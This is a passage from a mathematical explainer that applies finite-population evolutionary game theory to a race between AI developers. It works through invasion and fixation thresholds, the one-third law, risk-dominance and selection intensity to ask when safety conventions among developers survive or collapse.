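In an infinite population the first condition is enough, because the newcomers die out before there are enough of them to affect anyone's payoff. In a population of six developers, however, a single newcomer already affects everyone's payoff.

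For the safe convention in the early race, the invasion condition works out as

q < (Z − 2) / (2(Z − 1)).

The replacement condition has no simple exact form, but Nowak and colleagues found one for weak selection, which means that payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom. With the early-race payoffs, their inequality becomes

q < 2(Z − 2) / (5Z − 4).

At s = 1.5, the two conditions require the following setback risks.

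| Developers (Z) | Invasion opposed above p_r = | Replacement opposed above p_r = (weak selection) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Very many | 0.67 | 0.73 |

At every population size, a safe convention has more difficulty resisting replacement than resisting invasion. When the setback risk is between the two thresholds, the first defector earns less than its rivals but is more likely to convert them all than a neutral mutant would be. For six developers, this range is 0.73 to 0.79 under weak selection. At β = 0.1, the exact formula narrows it to 0.73 to 0.78, which still includes the worked example.

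*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) examines how far the two conditions can differ. In one of its games, strategies A and B are both stable in an infinite population. A earns 2.9 against itself and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against itself. A single A player is at a disadvantage at every population size, yet selection favours A's takeover in populations of 10 to 76 and opposes it in smaller and larger ones.

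The race has no lower limit of this kind. Taylor and colleagues prove that if A earns more against B than B earns against A, selection favours both invasion and replacement by A once the population is small enough. Always Unsafe meets this condition, since it earns q against a safe rival that earns nothing. In a small population, a developer can also get ahead of the average by reducing its rivals' earnings, which biologists call spiteful behaviour. With only two developers, the unsafe one is always ahead at any setback risk below 1. A third developer gives safety some protection, because two safe developers can then earn something from racing each other.

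Nowak and colleagues also show that if a convention is a strict Nash equilibrium and the payoffs and selection intensity are fixed, the chance that a lone newcomer replaces it falls towards zero as the population grows. But how large the population must be to protect the convention depends on both the game and the rule by which strategies spread. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, studied a game in which players choose how much to contribute to a public good. They showed that, for any finite population size, there are payoffs for which selection opposes the invasion of a slightly different contribution but still favours its fixation.

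With more than two strategies, Nowak and colleagues apply their two conditions to each pair. This is adequate if new strategies appear so rarely that at most two are ever present together, as Han and colleagues assume. With three present at once, the population no longer moves along a single line from k = 0 to k = Z, so the formula above does not apply. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) derives an approximation for a coordination game with three strategies that agrees closely with simulations when selection is weak.

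### The one-third law

When selection is weak and the population is large, the replacement condition reduces to the one-third law. If each of two strategies is the best reply to itself, selection favours a single newcomer's strategy replacing the other when the newcomer's invasion barrier is below one third, and opposes it when the barrier is higher.

The law follows from the formula for ρ. When β is small, g(k) is close to 1 − β × (payoff difference at k), so the sum in the denominator is roughly Z minus β times a weighted total of the payoff differences. The difference at k has weight Z − k, because g(k) appears in that many of the running products. Early steps therefore count most, since every successful takeover must pass through them and failed attempts are concentrated there too. In a large population, the average share of newcomers under these weights is one third. Because payoffs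 change linearly with this share, the result depends only on which strategy earns more when one third of the population uses the new one.

In the early race, if a third of developers are unsafe, a safe developer averages 1/3 and an unsafe one 5q/6. Selection opposes the lone unsafe developer when 5q/6 < 1/3, or q < 2/5, which means

p_r > 1 − 2/(5s).

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.73, which is coincidentally also the invasion threshold for a field of six. The safe convention is a classical ESS from 0.67 upwards, but between 0.67 and 0.73 its invasion barrier is below one third, too low to keep a lone defector's fixation probability below the neutral value under weak selection. For races between five developers instead of two, the threshold rises to 0.92.

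Nowak and colleagues derived the law to explain how cooperation could begin. In their model, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lone reciprocator, who cooperates first and then copies its opponent, enters a population of permanent defectors. With standard payoffs, selection in a large population favours the reciprocator's takeover if the game lasts more than three rounds on average. With only four players, the game must last more than 6.75 rounds on average, because helping a competitor does a player more harm when there are so few. In the AI race, safety is the established convention and the newcomer cuts corners, so the same mathematics gives a lone corner-cutter a chance of taking over, and a small population now works in the newcomer's favour.

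The law holds for many models of how strategies spread. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Lessard and Ladret extended it from the original birth-death model to a broad class of processes used in population genetics. The result requires letting selection become weak before letting the population become large (*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*). In practice, β must be small compared with 1/Z. In the numerical examples of *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), the weak-selection approximation fails once β reaches roughly 1/Z.

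The published race results are far outside this range. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, call selection weak if β × Z is much less than 1 and strong if it is much greater. With payoffs in units of B/W, β = 10 and Z = 100 give a product of 1,000. Even the lowest β that Han and colleagues tried for the early race, one hundredth as large, gives a product of 10.

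The one-third law can therefore be wrong about whether selection favours a lone defector. At p_r = 0.70 the barrier is 18 per cent, so by the law selection should favour the defector. But the exact formula for 100 developers at β = 0.1 gives a takeover probability of 0.0014, about a seventh of the neutral value. Under that formula, selection starts to oppose the takeover at a setback risk of about 0.69, compared with 0.73 under the law. In a small field the law errs in the opposite direction. At p_r = 0.75 the barrier is above a third, which should protect the convention, but under weak selection a lone defector has a better than neutral chance of takeover in any population of fewer than 20. The law is best kept for quick estimates, since a computer can calculate the exact sum almost instantly.

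Outside weak selection, the result also depends on the imitation rule. Under the Fermi rule, learners compare payoffs and imitate. Wu and colleagues proved that, among models in which successful individuals reproduce instead, only those with fitness rising exponentially with payoff give the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule in every game at every selection intensity. Nowak and colleagues used fitness that rises linearly with payoff, so any exact probabilities from their model would not carry over to the race, although their weak-selection inequality does.

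### What the hundred developers stand for

Han and colleagues set Z = 100 for their calculations. Han (2023) describes this population as 100 development teams, with companies and nations as examples, but does not claim that 100 is an empirical count. At p_r = 0.75, the takeover probability is 0.28 for six developers and 5 in a trillion for 100, so a reader who wants to apply the model to frontier AI has to decide which population size is more realistic.

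The best argument for a large Z is that it counts all the developers who learn from one another, who can far outnumber those competing in any one race. Engineers change employers, companies publish their methods, and a frontier developer could learn from a smaller firm or one in another industry. If it gave their experience the same weight as that of its closest competitors, it would have many safe developers to imitate after a mistake.

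Besides shared learning, the model assumes that all 100 developers are equally likely to race each other and that all compete for the same prize. A company that fine-tunes other firms' models for hospitals may have a lot to teach about precautions, but its income is little guide to what a frontier developer would gain by skipping them. Counting such companies in Z therefore adds safe role models whose payoffs aren't comparable to a frontier developer's.

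Counting teams within companies has a different problem, because the formula treats every change of strategy as a separate decision. If 100 teams belong to six companies and each company's management decides for all of its teams, only six decisions are independent, and the chance of a takeover is that of a population of six. Teams that can set their own precautions would count separately, but management would probably make the decision to shorten safety testing before a major release.

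If six frontier developers race and copy only each other, the probability that one defection converts all six is 0.28, regardless of how many smaller firms are outside the group. If the six instead race against and learn from 94 smaller firms on equal terms, the chance that they convert the whole population is only about two in a billion, even if all six become unsafe on the same day. The smaller firms protect the convention only if the leaders have a reason to copy them. Six therefore seems a better default population size than 100 for claims about the frontier, and the published results for 100 are better read as describing a broad industry of similar competitors.

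Both numbers also depend on the population staying the same size, which is doubtful for a young industry. Simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that the one-third law can fail in a growing population, where stronger selection can raise a lone newcomer's chances even if its barrier is a third or more. A defection while the field is still small has fewer developers to convert than a later one, so a calculation based on the eventual number of developers could badly underestimate the risk from early defections.

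## Risk-dominance: which convention is easier to overturn

A low fixation probability for unsafe newcomers means that a safe convention is hard to overturn, but an unsafe convention may be harder still. In the example of six developers at a setback risk of p_r = 0.75, one unsafe developer converts five safe ones with probability 0.28. By the same formula, one safe developer converts five unsafe ones with probability 0.002. Evolutionary game theorists would call unsafe development risk-dominant here, because it is more likely to replace safe development than to be replaced by it.

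### Strategic risk

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* to determine which of two strict Nash equilibria rational players would choose, without reference to evolution. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, which *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) traces to Rousseau. Each hunter either joins a stag hunt, which succeeds only if enough others join, or catches a hare alone. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria. Stag is worth more, but a hunter who doubts that enough others will join may sensibly choose hare.

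The "risk" in risk-dominance is this uncertainty about what others will do. It is neither the danger of AI nor the setback risk p_r, which matters only through its effect on payoffs. If unsafe development is risk-dominant, a developer with no idea what its rival will do expects to earn more by skipping precautions. The word "safe" can also mislead, because van Damme and Carlsson use it for hunting hare, whose nearest counterpart in the AI race is unsafe development.

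For a symmetric game between two players, Harsanyi and Selten's test compares what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. In the early race, a developer who abandons the safe convention gives up 1/2 and gets q, the risk-adjusted speed (1 − p_r) × s. One who abandons the unsafe convention gives up q/2 and gets nothing. Safe development is risk-dominant if its deviation loss is the larger one:

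1/2 − q > q/2, that is, q < 1/3.

At p_r = 0.75 and s = 1.5, q is 0.375. A developer loses 0.125 by deviating from the safe convention and 0.1875 by deviating from the unsafe one, so unsafe development is risk-dominant. A developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe therefore expects more from unsafe development (0.28) than from safe development (0.25). Safe development has the higher expected payoff only if the developer is more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will also be safe.

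Harsanyi and Selten also used a simpler criterion, payoff-dominance, which selects the equilibrium in which everyone earns more. At p_r = 0.75 this is the safe convention, where each developer earns 0.5 instead of 0.19. When the two criteria disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten followed payoff-dominance, because they thought rational players can rely on each other to choose what is best for all. Harsanyi later abandoned this ranking. Van Damme and Carlsson also doubt it, and ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet but loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

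Payoff-dominance matters even less in an imitation model, because developers compare their payoffs with those of others in the same population. In an unsafe population, nobody earns the 0.5 that each developer would earn if all were safe.

### Comparing the two takeovers

The evolutionary definition compares two fixation probabilities, and the derivation in the previous section already contains their ratio. One safe developer converts an unsafe population exactly when the other Z − 1 developers fail to convert it. The probability of that failure is the last of the Z increments in the earlier sum, which equals the unsafe newcomer's fixation probability multiplied by every g(k). *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* therefore gives

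safe newcomer's probability / unsafe newcomer's probability = g(1) × g(2) × … × g(Z − 1).

For six developers at p_r = 0.75, this product is 0.007 (the last entry in the earlier table), so an unsafe takeover is about 150 times as likely as a safe one.

Under the Fermi rule, each g(k) is an exponential, so multiplying them adds up their exponents. The ratio becomes e^(β × D), where D is the payoff advantage of safe developers summed over every mixed population, from one unsafe developer to Z − 1. With the early-race payoffs,

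D = [(Z − 2) − q(3Z − 2)] / 4.

Safe development is risk-dominant if D is positive, which requires q < (Z − 2)/(3Z − 2). As the population grows, this limit approaches 1/3, and the condition becomes the one that Han and colleagues published for the early race:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.78. Han and colleagues reach it with a shortcut for large populations that adds each strategy's payoffs against safe and unsafe rivals. Safe development gets 1/2 + 0 and unsafe development gets q + q/2. Restoring the small per-round payoffs used earlier lowers the threshold only to 0.77.

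The invasion barrier is also above one half when q < 1/3, because (1 − 2q)/(1 − q) > 1/2 gives 2 − 4q > 1 − q, which simplifies to q < 1/3. The two tests agree because the payoff difference is linear in the unsafe share, so its average over all shares equals its value at 50 per cent. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) states the same test for two-player games under weak selection: a strategy is risk-dominant if and only if it needs less than half the population to gain the advantage.

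In large populations, the evolutionary test therefore agrees with Harsanyi and Selten's for races between two developers. Under the Fermi rule, the tests agree at every selection intensity β above zero, because β multiplies D without changing its sign. They agree less generally under other rules. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) reports that the condition holds for a variety of birth-death processes when selection is weak, but only for some special processes at any intensity. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) also finds that models based on reproduction and on pairwise imitation are equivalent under weak selection.

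The two tests can disagree in a small population. For six developers, q must be below 4/16, which raises the threshold for p_r from 0.78 to 0.83. At p_r = 0.80, Harsanyi and Selten's test favours safe development, and so does the evolutionary test for 100 developers. But among six developers at β = 10, one unsafe developer takes over a safe population with probability 0.09, while one safe developer takes over an unsafe population with probability 0.01. Safe developers are at a disadvantage in a small population because they never count themselves among their rivals, and this is enough to reverse the ranking.

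### Compliance, dilemma and innovation

Han and colleagues combine the risk-dominance threshold with the threshold at which developers get a higher payoff if they all act safely than if they all cut corners. These two thresholds divide early races into three zones. The figures in brackets are for s = 1.5.

- In the compliance zone, p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s) (0.78). Developers earn more if all are safe, and imitation favours safety.
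- In the dilemma zone, p_r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) (0.33 to 0.78). Developers would still earn more if all were safe, but imitation favours unsafe development.
- In the innovation zone, p_r is below 1 − 1/s (0.33). Unsafe development pays developers more collectively, and imitation favours it.

They conclude that regulation to enforce safety is needed only in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone it would sacrifice the gains from speed, and in the compliance zone it would have no effect. A larger speed gain from skipping precautions raises both boundaries. If skipping them triples the pace, the dilemma zone covers setback risks from 0.67 to 0.89, so a race with a risk of 0.80 moves from the compliance zone into the dilemma zone even though the technology is no more dangerous.

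The dilemma zone covers two situations that call for different policies. At s = 1.5 and a setback risk below 0.67, the first unsafe developer gains, so a regulator would have to enforce safety throughout the race. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the safe convention is stable, so a regulator who brought the unsafe share below the invasion barrier could then relax enforcement, as long as no later disturbance pushed the share back above it.

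Regulation could still have an effect in the compliance zone. Unsafe development remains evolutionarily stable at any setback risk below 1, so an industry that is already unsafe can stay unsafe there for a long time. At p_r = 0.80, more than 40 per cent of a large population would have to become safe before safe developers earned more than unsafe ones. Han and colleagues' conclusion that regulation would have no effect describes the average over a very long run, in which developers occasionally try strategies at random. They do allow that encouraging safety in this zone could speed up its adoption, and for an industry that runs only one race, that speed may matter more than the long-run average.

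Risk-dominance is also useful for testing remedies. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a strategy that always takes precautions but slows down any rival that skipped them in the previous round, which also slows the punisher somewhat. In the most severe version, both developers come to a halt and neither wins the prize. An unsafe developer then earns almost nothing against a punisher, compared with q against an ordinary safe developer. The condition for punishers to be risk-dominant becomes 1/2 > q/2, which holds throughout the dilemma zone. At s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.33. Punishment therefore makes a safe convention much harder to overturn, but it gives no one a reason to be the first to adopt that convention, because a punisher surrounded by unsafe developers still earns less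 than they do.

### The thresholds side by side

The tests so far give five thresholds for q in a large population where each race is between two developers. The table converts these thresholds to setback risks for s = 1.5.

| Safe development passes the test if … | Condition | Setback risk p_r above | Invasion barrier at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe | q < 1 | 0.33 | none |
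| a rare unsafe developer earns less than safe ones (stability) | q < 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| selection opposes takeover by one unsafe developer (one-third law) | q < 2/5 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
| a safe takeover is likelier than an unsafe one (risk-dominance) | q < 1/3 | 0.78 | 1/2 |
| selection favours takeover by one safe developer (one-third law) | q < 1/4 | 0.83 | 2/3 |

The last row applies the one-third law in the opposite direction. A single safe developer among unsafe ones has a better than neutral chance of taking over if safe development has the higher payoff when a third of the population is safe. The unsafe share that safe development can tolerate must therefore be at least two thirds.

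At a setback risk of p_r = 0.75, the safe convention passes the first three tests and fails the other two, so it is stable but risk-dominated. Weak selection opposes a takeover by a single developer in either direction at any setback risk between 0.73 and 0.83. Both conventions are therefore hard to overturn in this range, and risk-dominance only shows which takeover is more likely.

The one-third rows are the least dependable. *Universality of weak selection* identifies imitation and reproduction rules for which the one-third law fails, and even where the law holds, the thresholds move as selection gets stronger. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, the finite-population criterion for stability becomes the ordinary one under strong selection. The 0.73 in the table then falls towards 0.67, and the 0.83 rises towards 1 because an unsafe convention is stable at any setback risk below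 1. Under the Fermi rule, the risk-dominance threshold does not change with selection strength, so it is a convenient boundary when β is unknown.

The first two rows still hold if the zero in the payoff table is changed, but the other three do not. If a safe developer collects the prize after its rival's setback, a safe takeover becomes more likely than an unsafe one once the setback risk passes 0.54, but the safe convention is not stable until the risk reaches 0.67. Between those values, an unsafe newcomer can still invade, but the population moves toward a mixture of strategies, so comparing the chances of complete takeover is a poor guide to which mix of strategies it will have most of the time.

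### A ranking without a clock

Risk-dominance depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so it does not show whether a convention will fall within months or last practically forever. With 100 developers and β = 10, one unsafe developer takes over a safe population about two times in three at p_r = 0.60, and about 5 times in a trillion at p_r = 0.75. Both races are in the dilemma zone. At p_r = 0.75, an unsafe takeover is roughly 850 trillion times as likely as a safe one, but it would still take about 200 billion attempts on average.

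A larger population makes the ranking more decisive but the takeover slower. At p_r = 0.75, the ratio in favour of unsafe development is about 150 with six developers and about 850 trillion with 100, because the payoff differences accumulate over more steps. The same accumulation protects the safe convention while unsafe developers are few, so a large ratio does not indicate that the convention is about to collapse.

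Theorists justify the ratio by how a population divides its time over a long period. If random changes of strategy are rare and equally likely in either direction, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* explains that the population spends more time in the convention that takes fewer attempts to reach. Six developers at p_r = 0.75 would spend about 99 per cent of their time unsafe. This figure applies to an industry that has switched between the conventions so many times that its starting point no longer matters. For a field that begins with a safe convention and expects a winner within a decade, the relevant quantity is the time until the first takeover, which depends on how often developers experiment (covered in the section on mutation).

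The objection is much weaker when there are few developers. With six developers and a setback risk of p_r = 0.75, an unsafe takeover would take fewer than four attempts on average, compared with more than 500 for a safe one. The ranking then describes something that could happen within one AI race. With 100 developers and the same setback risk, the invasion barrier and the fixation probability are better guides than the race's zone.

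### More competitors in each race

So far, two developers have met in each race. The stability condition for N competitors, q < 1/N, is equivalent to

p_r > 1 − 1/(Ns).

For risk-dominance in a large population, Han and colleagues add up each strategy's payoffs over every possible number of safe rivals, from none to N − 1. A safe developer earns something only when all its rivals are safe, so its total is 1/N in units of B/W. An unsafe developer earns q if it is the only one, q/2 if there are two, and so on down to q/N. Its total is q × H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Safe development is risk-dominant if q < 1/(N × H_N), or

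p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

| Competitors in each race (N) | Stable above p_r = | Risk-dominant above p_r = |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

These values are again for s = 1.5. The threshold for collective preference stays at 0.33 for any N, so more competitors widen the dilemma zone and shrink the compliance zone. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race.

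With more than two competitors, risk-dominance no longer means that the barrier exceeds one half. For N = 5, the barrier at the risk-dominance threshold is only about 30 per cent. When the unsafe share is above that level, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones, but only slightly, because several of them usually have to split the prize. This small advantage over a wide range of shares balances the large advantage safe developers have when nearly everyone is safe.

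The evolutionary test also differs from Harsanyi and Selten's. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four theories of how players choose between equilibria in a stag hunt, and found that they agree for two players but generally differ for more. The theories also differ when their rules are applied to a five-developer race at s = 1.5.

| What a developer assumes about its four rivals | Safe development selected above p_r = |
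|---|---|
| All four are safe or all four are unsafe, with equal probability | 0.89 |
| Each rival is independently safe with a probability derived from Harsanyi and Selten's theory | 0.92 |
| Every number of safe rivals from zero to four is equally likely | 0.94 |
| Each rival independently chooses as if by tossing a coin | 0.98 |

Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about how far rivals' beliefs and choices are correlated. Correlation helps safety in the race because a safe developer benefits only if all its rivals are safe. If each of four rivals has an even chance of being safe, all four are safe one time in 16 when they choose independently, but half the time when they all make the same choice. Developers who expect their rivals to follow or abandon a common standard together should therefore be willing to stay safe at a lower setback risk than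 developers who expect each rival to decide alone.

The 0.94 in the third row is also Han and colleagues' evolutionary threshold. Van Damme and Carlsson derive the equal weighting by assuming that each hunter observes the value of a hare with a small error. In Han and colleagues' model, the equal weighting arises because a population moving from one convention to the other must pass through every intermediate number of unsafe developers. These two different arguments support the same averaging rule, although van Damme and Carlsson proved theirs only for stag hunts, in which one strategy has a fixed payoff.

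Like the two-developer threshold, 0.94 assumes a large population. With only six developers, five of whom meet in each race, the threshold rises to 0.99. If all six compete in every race, no setback risk below 1 makes safe development risk-dominant. At p_r = 0.95, for example, the first of the six to skip precautions lowers its own expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.075, so safe development by all six is a Nash equilibrium. But its five rivals now earn nothing, so developers who learn by comparing themselves with one another will see the unsafe developer as the one to copy. A developer who compared its payoff with what it earned before the defection would instead conclude that skipping precautions had left it worse off.

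## Selection intensity: how sharply developers respond to payoffs

With six developers, a setback risk of p_r = 0.75 and a selection intensity of β = 0.1, one defector has a 28 per cent chance of converting everyone else. The value of β is an assumption, and changing it changes that chance a good deal.

β describes how developers learn. A developer deciding whether to copy a rival may know the rival's announcements but not its accounts, and so misjudge which of them is doing better. It may also be unable to tell whether a successful rival owes its lead to skipping precautions or to better engineers and more chips. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, defend the study of weak selection on similar grounds, since success usually has many causes and the game under study is only one of them. Poor information and tangled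 causes both mean a low β. A developer whose board compares its results with competitors' every quarter, and changes course when it falls behind, has a high one.

If reluctant developers ignore nine out of ten chances to reconsider their strategy, switches in both directions become ten times rarer, so a takeover takes ten times as long but is no less likely. Developers might instead need a clear payoff advantage before they have an even chance of switching. *Universality of weak selection* covers an imitation rule of this kind, and under weak selection this reluctance has the same effect as raising β, by at most a factor of two. These developers switch less often overall, but a larger share of their switches are towards the strategy that pays more.

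### The payoff scale

A value of β can be interpreted only if the payoff scale is known. If profits are recorded in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, β must be one thousandth as large to leave behaviour unchanged. Traulsen and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all payoffs does not affect behaviour.

Under the Fermi rule, a role model must earn 2.2/β more than a learner before the learner copies it nine times out of ten. In the early race, the prize per round, B/W, is 100.

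| β | Payoff gap at which a learner copies the better earner 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 2.2 |

At β = 0.01, the required payoff gap is larger than any that can occur in the early race at s = 1.5, where even an unsafe developer with no setback risk earns only about 150 per round. At β = 0.1, the value used in most published race results, individual choices are still noisy. When the first of six developers defects at p_r = 0.75, it earns 2.5 less than its rivals, yet a safe developer that compares itself with the defector copies it 44 per cent of the time. But β = 0.1 counts as strong selection under Wu and colleagues' definition, which multiplies β by the population size. Small biases at each step accumulate over the many steps of a takeover, so a population of 100 can behave almost predictably even though its members often make mistakes.

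The same β has much less effect in the late race, where payoffs are around 1 instead of 50. With a million rounds, a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, a lone unsafe developer earns about 0.13 less than safe ones. At β = 0.1, a learner comparing the two strategies copies the better one 50.3 per cent of the time. If only Always Safe and Always Unsafe are available and random changes of strategy are rare, a population of 100 would be unsafe 29 per cent of the time in the long run. At β = 1, the time spent unsafe falls to about 0.015 per cent.

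When Han and colleagues lengthen the race but keep β at 0.1, they make the prize more distant and also make developers less responsive to who is ahead. If real developers judge results in percentage terms, a late race would need a larger β than an early one, and safe development would dominate the late race more completely than a fixed β suggests.

Values of β are also not always comparable between articles. Traulsen and colleagues add up a player's payoffs over all its opponents, whereas Han and colleagues average them. In a population of 100, each player has 99 opponents, so the same β is 99 times as strong in the first model as in the second.

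### Why a moderate response helps the invader most

Among six developers at p_r = 0.75, a defector's chance of taking over rises at first as selection gets stronger (higher β), and then falls. The rise occurs even though the defector earns less than its rivals. The table uses the early race with s = 1.5 and B/W = 100, and leaves out the small payoffs earned in each round.

| β | A second developer defects before the first returns to safety | Takeover once two are unsafe | Takeover from one defector |
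|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. As β grows, mistaken copying of the first defector becomes rarer, but a takeover from two defectors becomes more likely. Between β = 0 and β = 0.1, the gain at the later steps outweighs the loss at the first step. The takeover probability peaks at about 0.29 when β = 0.15 and drops below the neutral value of 0.17 when β is about 0.6. At β = 10, it is roughly one in 70 billion.

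McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, found that cooperators can also do best at an intermediate selection intensity when the population forms a star, with one central individual connected to all the others. With 2,000 individuals, a single cooperator's chance of takeover at the best intensity was nearly 140 times the neutral value, although weak selection worked against it. A cooperator needed enough noise to reach the centre with other cooperators around it, and enough selection to spread from there. In the AI race, the effect requires no such network and benefits the unsafe strategy.

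This rise and fall occurs only if the first defector earns less than its rivals but weak selection still favours its takeover. With six developers, both conditions hold when the setback risk is between 0.73 and 0.79. Outside this range, stronger selection either only raises the chance of takeover or only lowers it.

| β | Takeover at p_r = 0.72 | Takeover at p_r = 0.75 | Takeover at p_r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
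| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 2 in a million |

At p_r = 0.72, even the first defector gains, so a takeover is almost certain when developers follow payoffs closely. Better information about rivals' earnings could therefore protect a safe convention or overturn it.

Suppose that new disclosure rules raised β from 0.1 to 1. The chance of collapse after one defection would fall from 0.28 to 0.07 at a setback risk of 0.75, but double from 0.43 to 0.88 at 0.72. Since nobody can estimate the setback risk that precisely, the model gives no general reason to think that such disclosure would make AI development safer. (Disclosure of accidents is another question, because it might change what developers believe about the risk itself.)

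### What does not depend on β

At p_r = 0.75, one unsafe developer is more likely to convert five safe ones than one safe developer is to convert five unsafe ones, at every selection intensity β tested. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.6 at β = 0.01, about 150 at β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ at β = 1. Both takeovers are rare at β = 1, but a takeover by the safe developer is practically impossible.

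The statement "selection favours unsafe development" is therefore ambiguous. McAvoy and colleagues distinguish several meanings that coincide under weak selection in simple games but differ when selection is stronger. At β = 1, selection favours unsafe development if the test is whether an unsafe takeover is more likely than a safe one. But selection also makes an unsafe takeover less likely than it would be if payoffs had no influence, and in that sense opposes unsafe development. Increasing β further would make an unsafe takeover even less likely.

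Under the Fermi rule, β never changes which takeover is more likely. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, prove that this also holds for a wide range of learning rules under two conditions. First, payoffs from different opponents must add up, so that the payoff difference changes linearly with the number of unsafe developers. Second, the chance of copying must depend on payoffs only through their difference. Races between two developers under the Fermi rule meet both conditions.

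The proof uses a symmetry. At the risk-dominance threshold, the advantage of safe developers when k developers are unsafe equals their disadvantage when k developers are safe. A lone unsafe developer and a lone safe one therefore face the same sequence of payoff disadvantages as their strategies spread, so they are equally likely to take over at any selection intensity β. A higher setback risk shifts every payoff difference in favour of safety, which makes the lone safe developer more likely to take over than the lone unsafe one whenever β is above zero.

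Changing β leaves the threshold in place but alters how sharply it divides safe from unsafe races. In a population of 100 developers choosing between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, with rare random changes of strategy, the long-run share of time spent unsafe falls from 90 to 10 per cent over the following ranges.

| β | Setback risks over which the unsafe share falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.779 to 0.783 |
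| 0.01 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.58 to 0.98 |

At β = 0.001, the boundary between the dilemma and compliance zones blurs. A race with a setback risk of 0.80 is in the compliance zone, yet the population would be unsafe 45 per cent of the time. Small populations also blur the boundary. With six developers at β = 0.1, the share of time spent unsafe falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the setback risk rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

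### What the published robustness checks show

Han and colleagues repeated their early-race calculations at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with and without the conditional strategy. They used 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to compare races of different lengths. The zones did not move, and the authors report that their observations hold at all of these intensities.

For two strategies, this agreement had to occur because the proof by Antal and colleagues fixes the boundary at every β. The calculations with three strategies are more informative because the proof does not cover them. Even there, the early race is an easy case because the conditional strategy earns almost the same as Always Safe against an unsafe rival, so the population has little more than two distinct options.

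The checks also measure only how often a population of 100 uses each strategy in the long run, so their robustness to β does not imply that the danger from one defector is also robust. In the sweep for six developers, that danger changes by a factor of four between β = 0.1 and 1, even though the more likely takeover stays the same.

Han and colleagues link their case for encouraging precautions in the compliance zone to low values of β, at which developers don't reliably imitate strategies with higher payoffs. The 45 per cent figure above supports their case, since safe development prevails in that zone only if developers respond strongly enough to payoffs.

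### How far weak-selection results carry

The one-third law, which assumes weak selection, predicts that a lone defector among 100 developers at p_r = 0.70 is more likely to take over than under neutral drift. This is correct at β = 0.01, where the chance of takeover is 0.017, compared with 0.01 under neutral drift. The prediction is wrong at β = 0.1, so the law fails within the range of β that Han and colleagues tested.

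In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) found that with two strategies and two players, the ranking of strategies by long-run frequency stays the same as selection grows stronger, under any imitation rule in which higher payoffs attract more copying. With three players, the ranking still holds under the Fermi rule but can reverse under another rule whose curve looks nearly the same. The thresholds for races between three or more developers are therefore less reliable than those for two, since nobody knows exactly how developers respond to payoffs.

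With three or more strategies, the ranking can change with selection intensity even in two-player games. Wu and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and found at least one change of rank in about a quarter of those with three strategies, and in a larger share of those with more. They also prove that the ranking can change at intermediate intensities even when it is the same under weak and strong selection. In one of their examples, players can contribute to a common fund, free-ride, or contribute and punish free-riders. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but free-riders overtake them at moderate intensities. Testing at a single β could therefore make proposals to protect safe development by having developers punish unsafe rivals look more effective than they are.

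Random payoffs are a harsh test because real strategies are often similar. In the simulations in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), every qualitative conclusion drawn from weak selection also held at higher intensities. A particular race model still has to be run at several values of β to check whether the same is true of it.

### Copying by payoff difference or by payoff ratio

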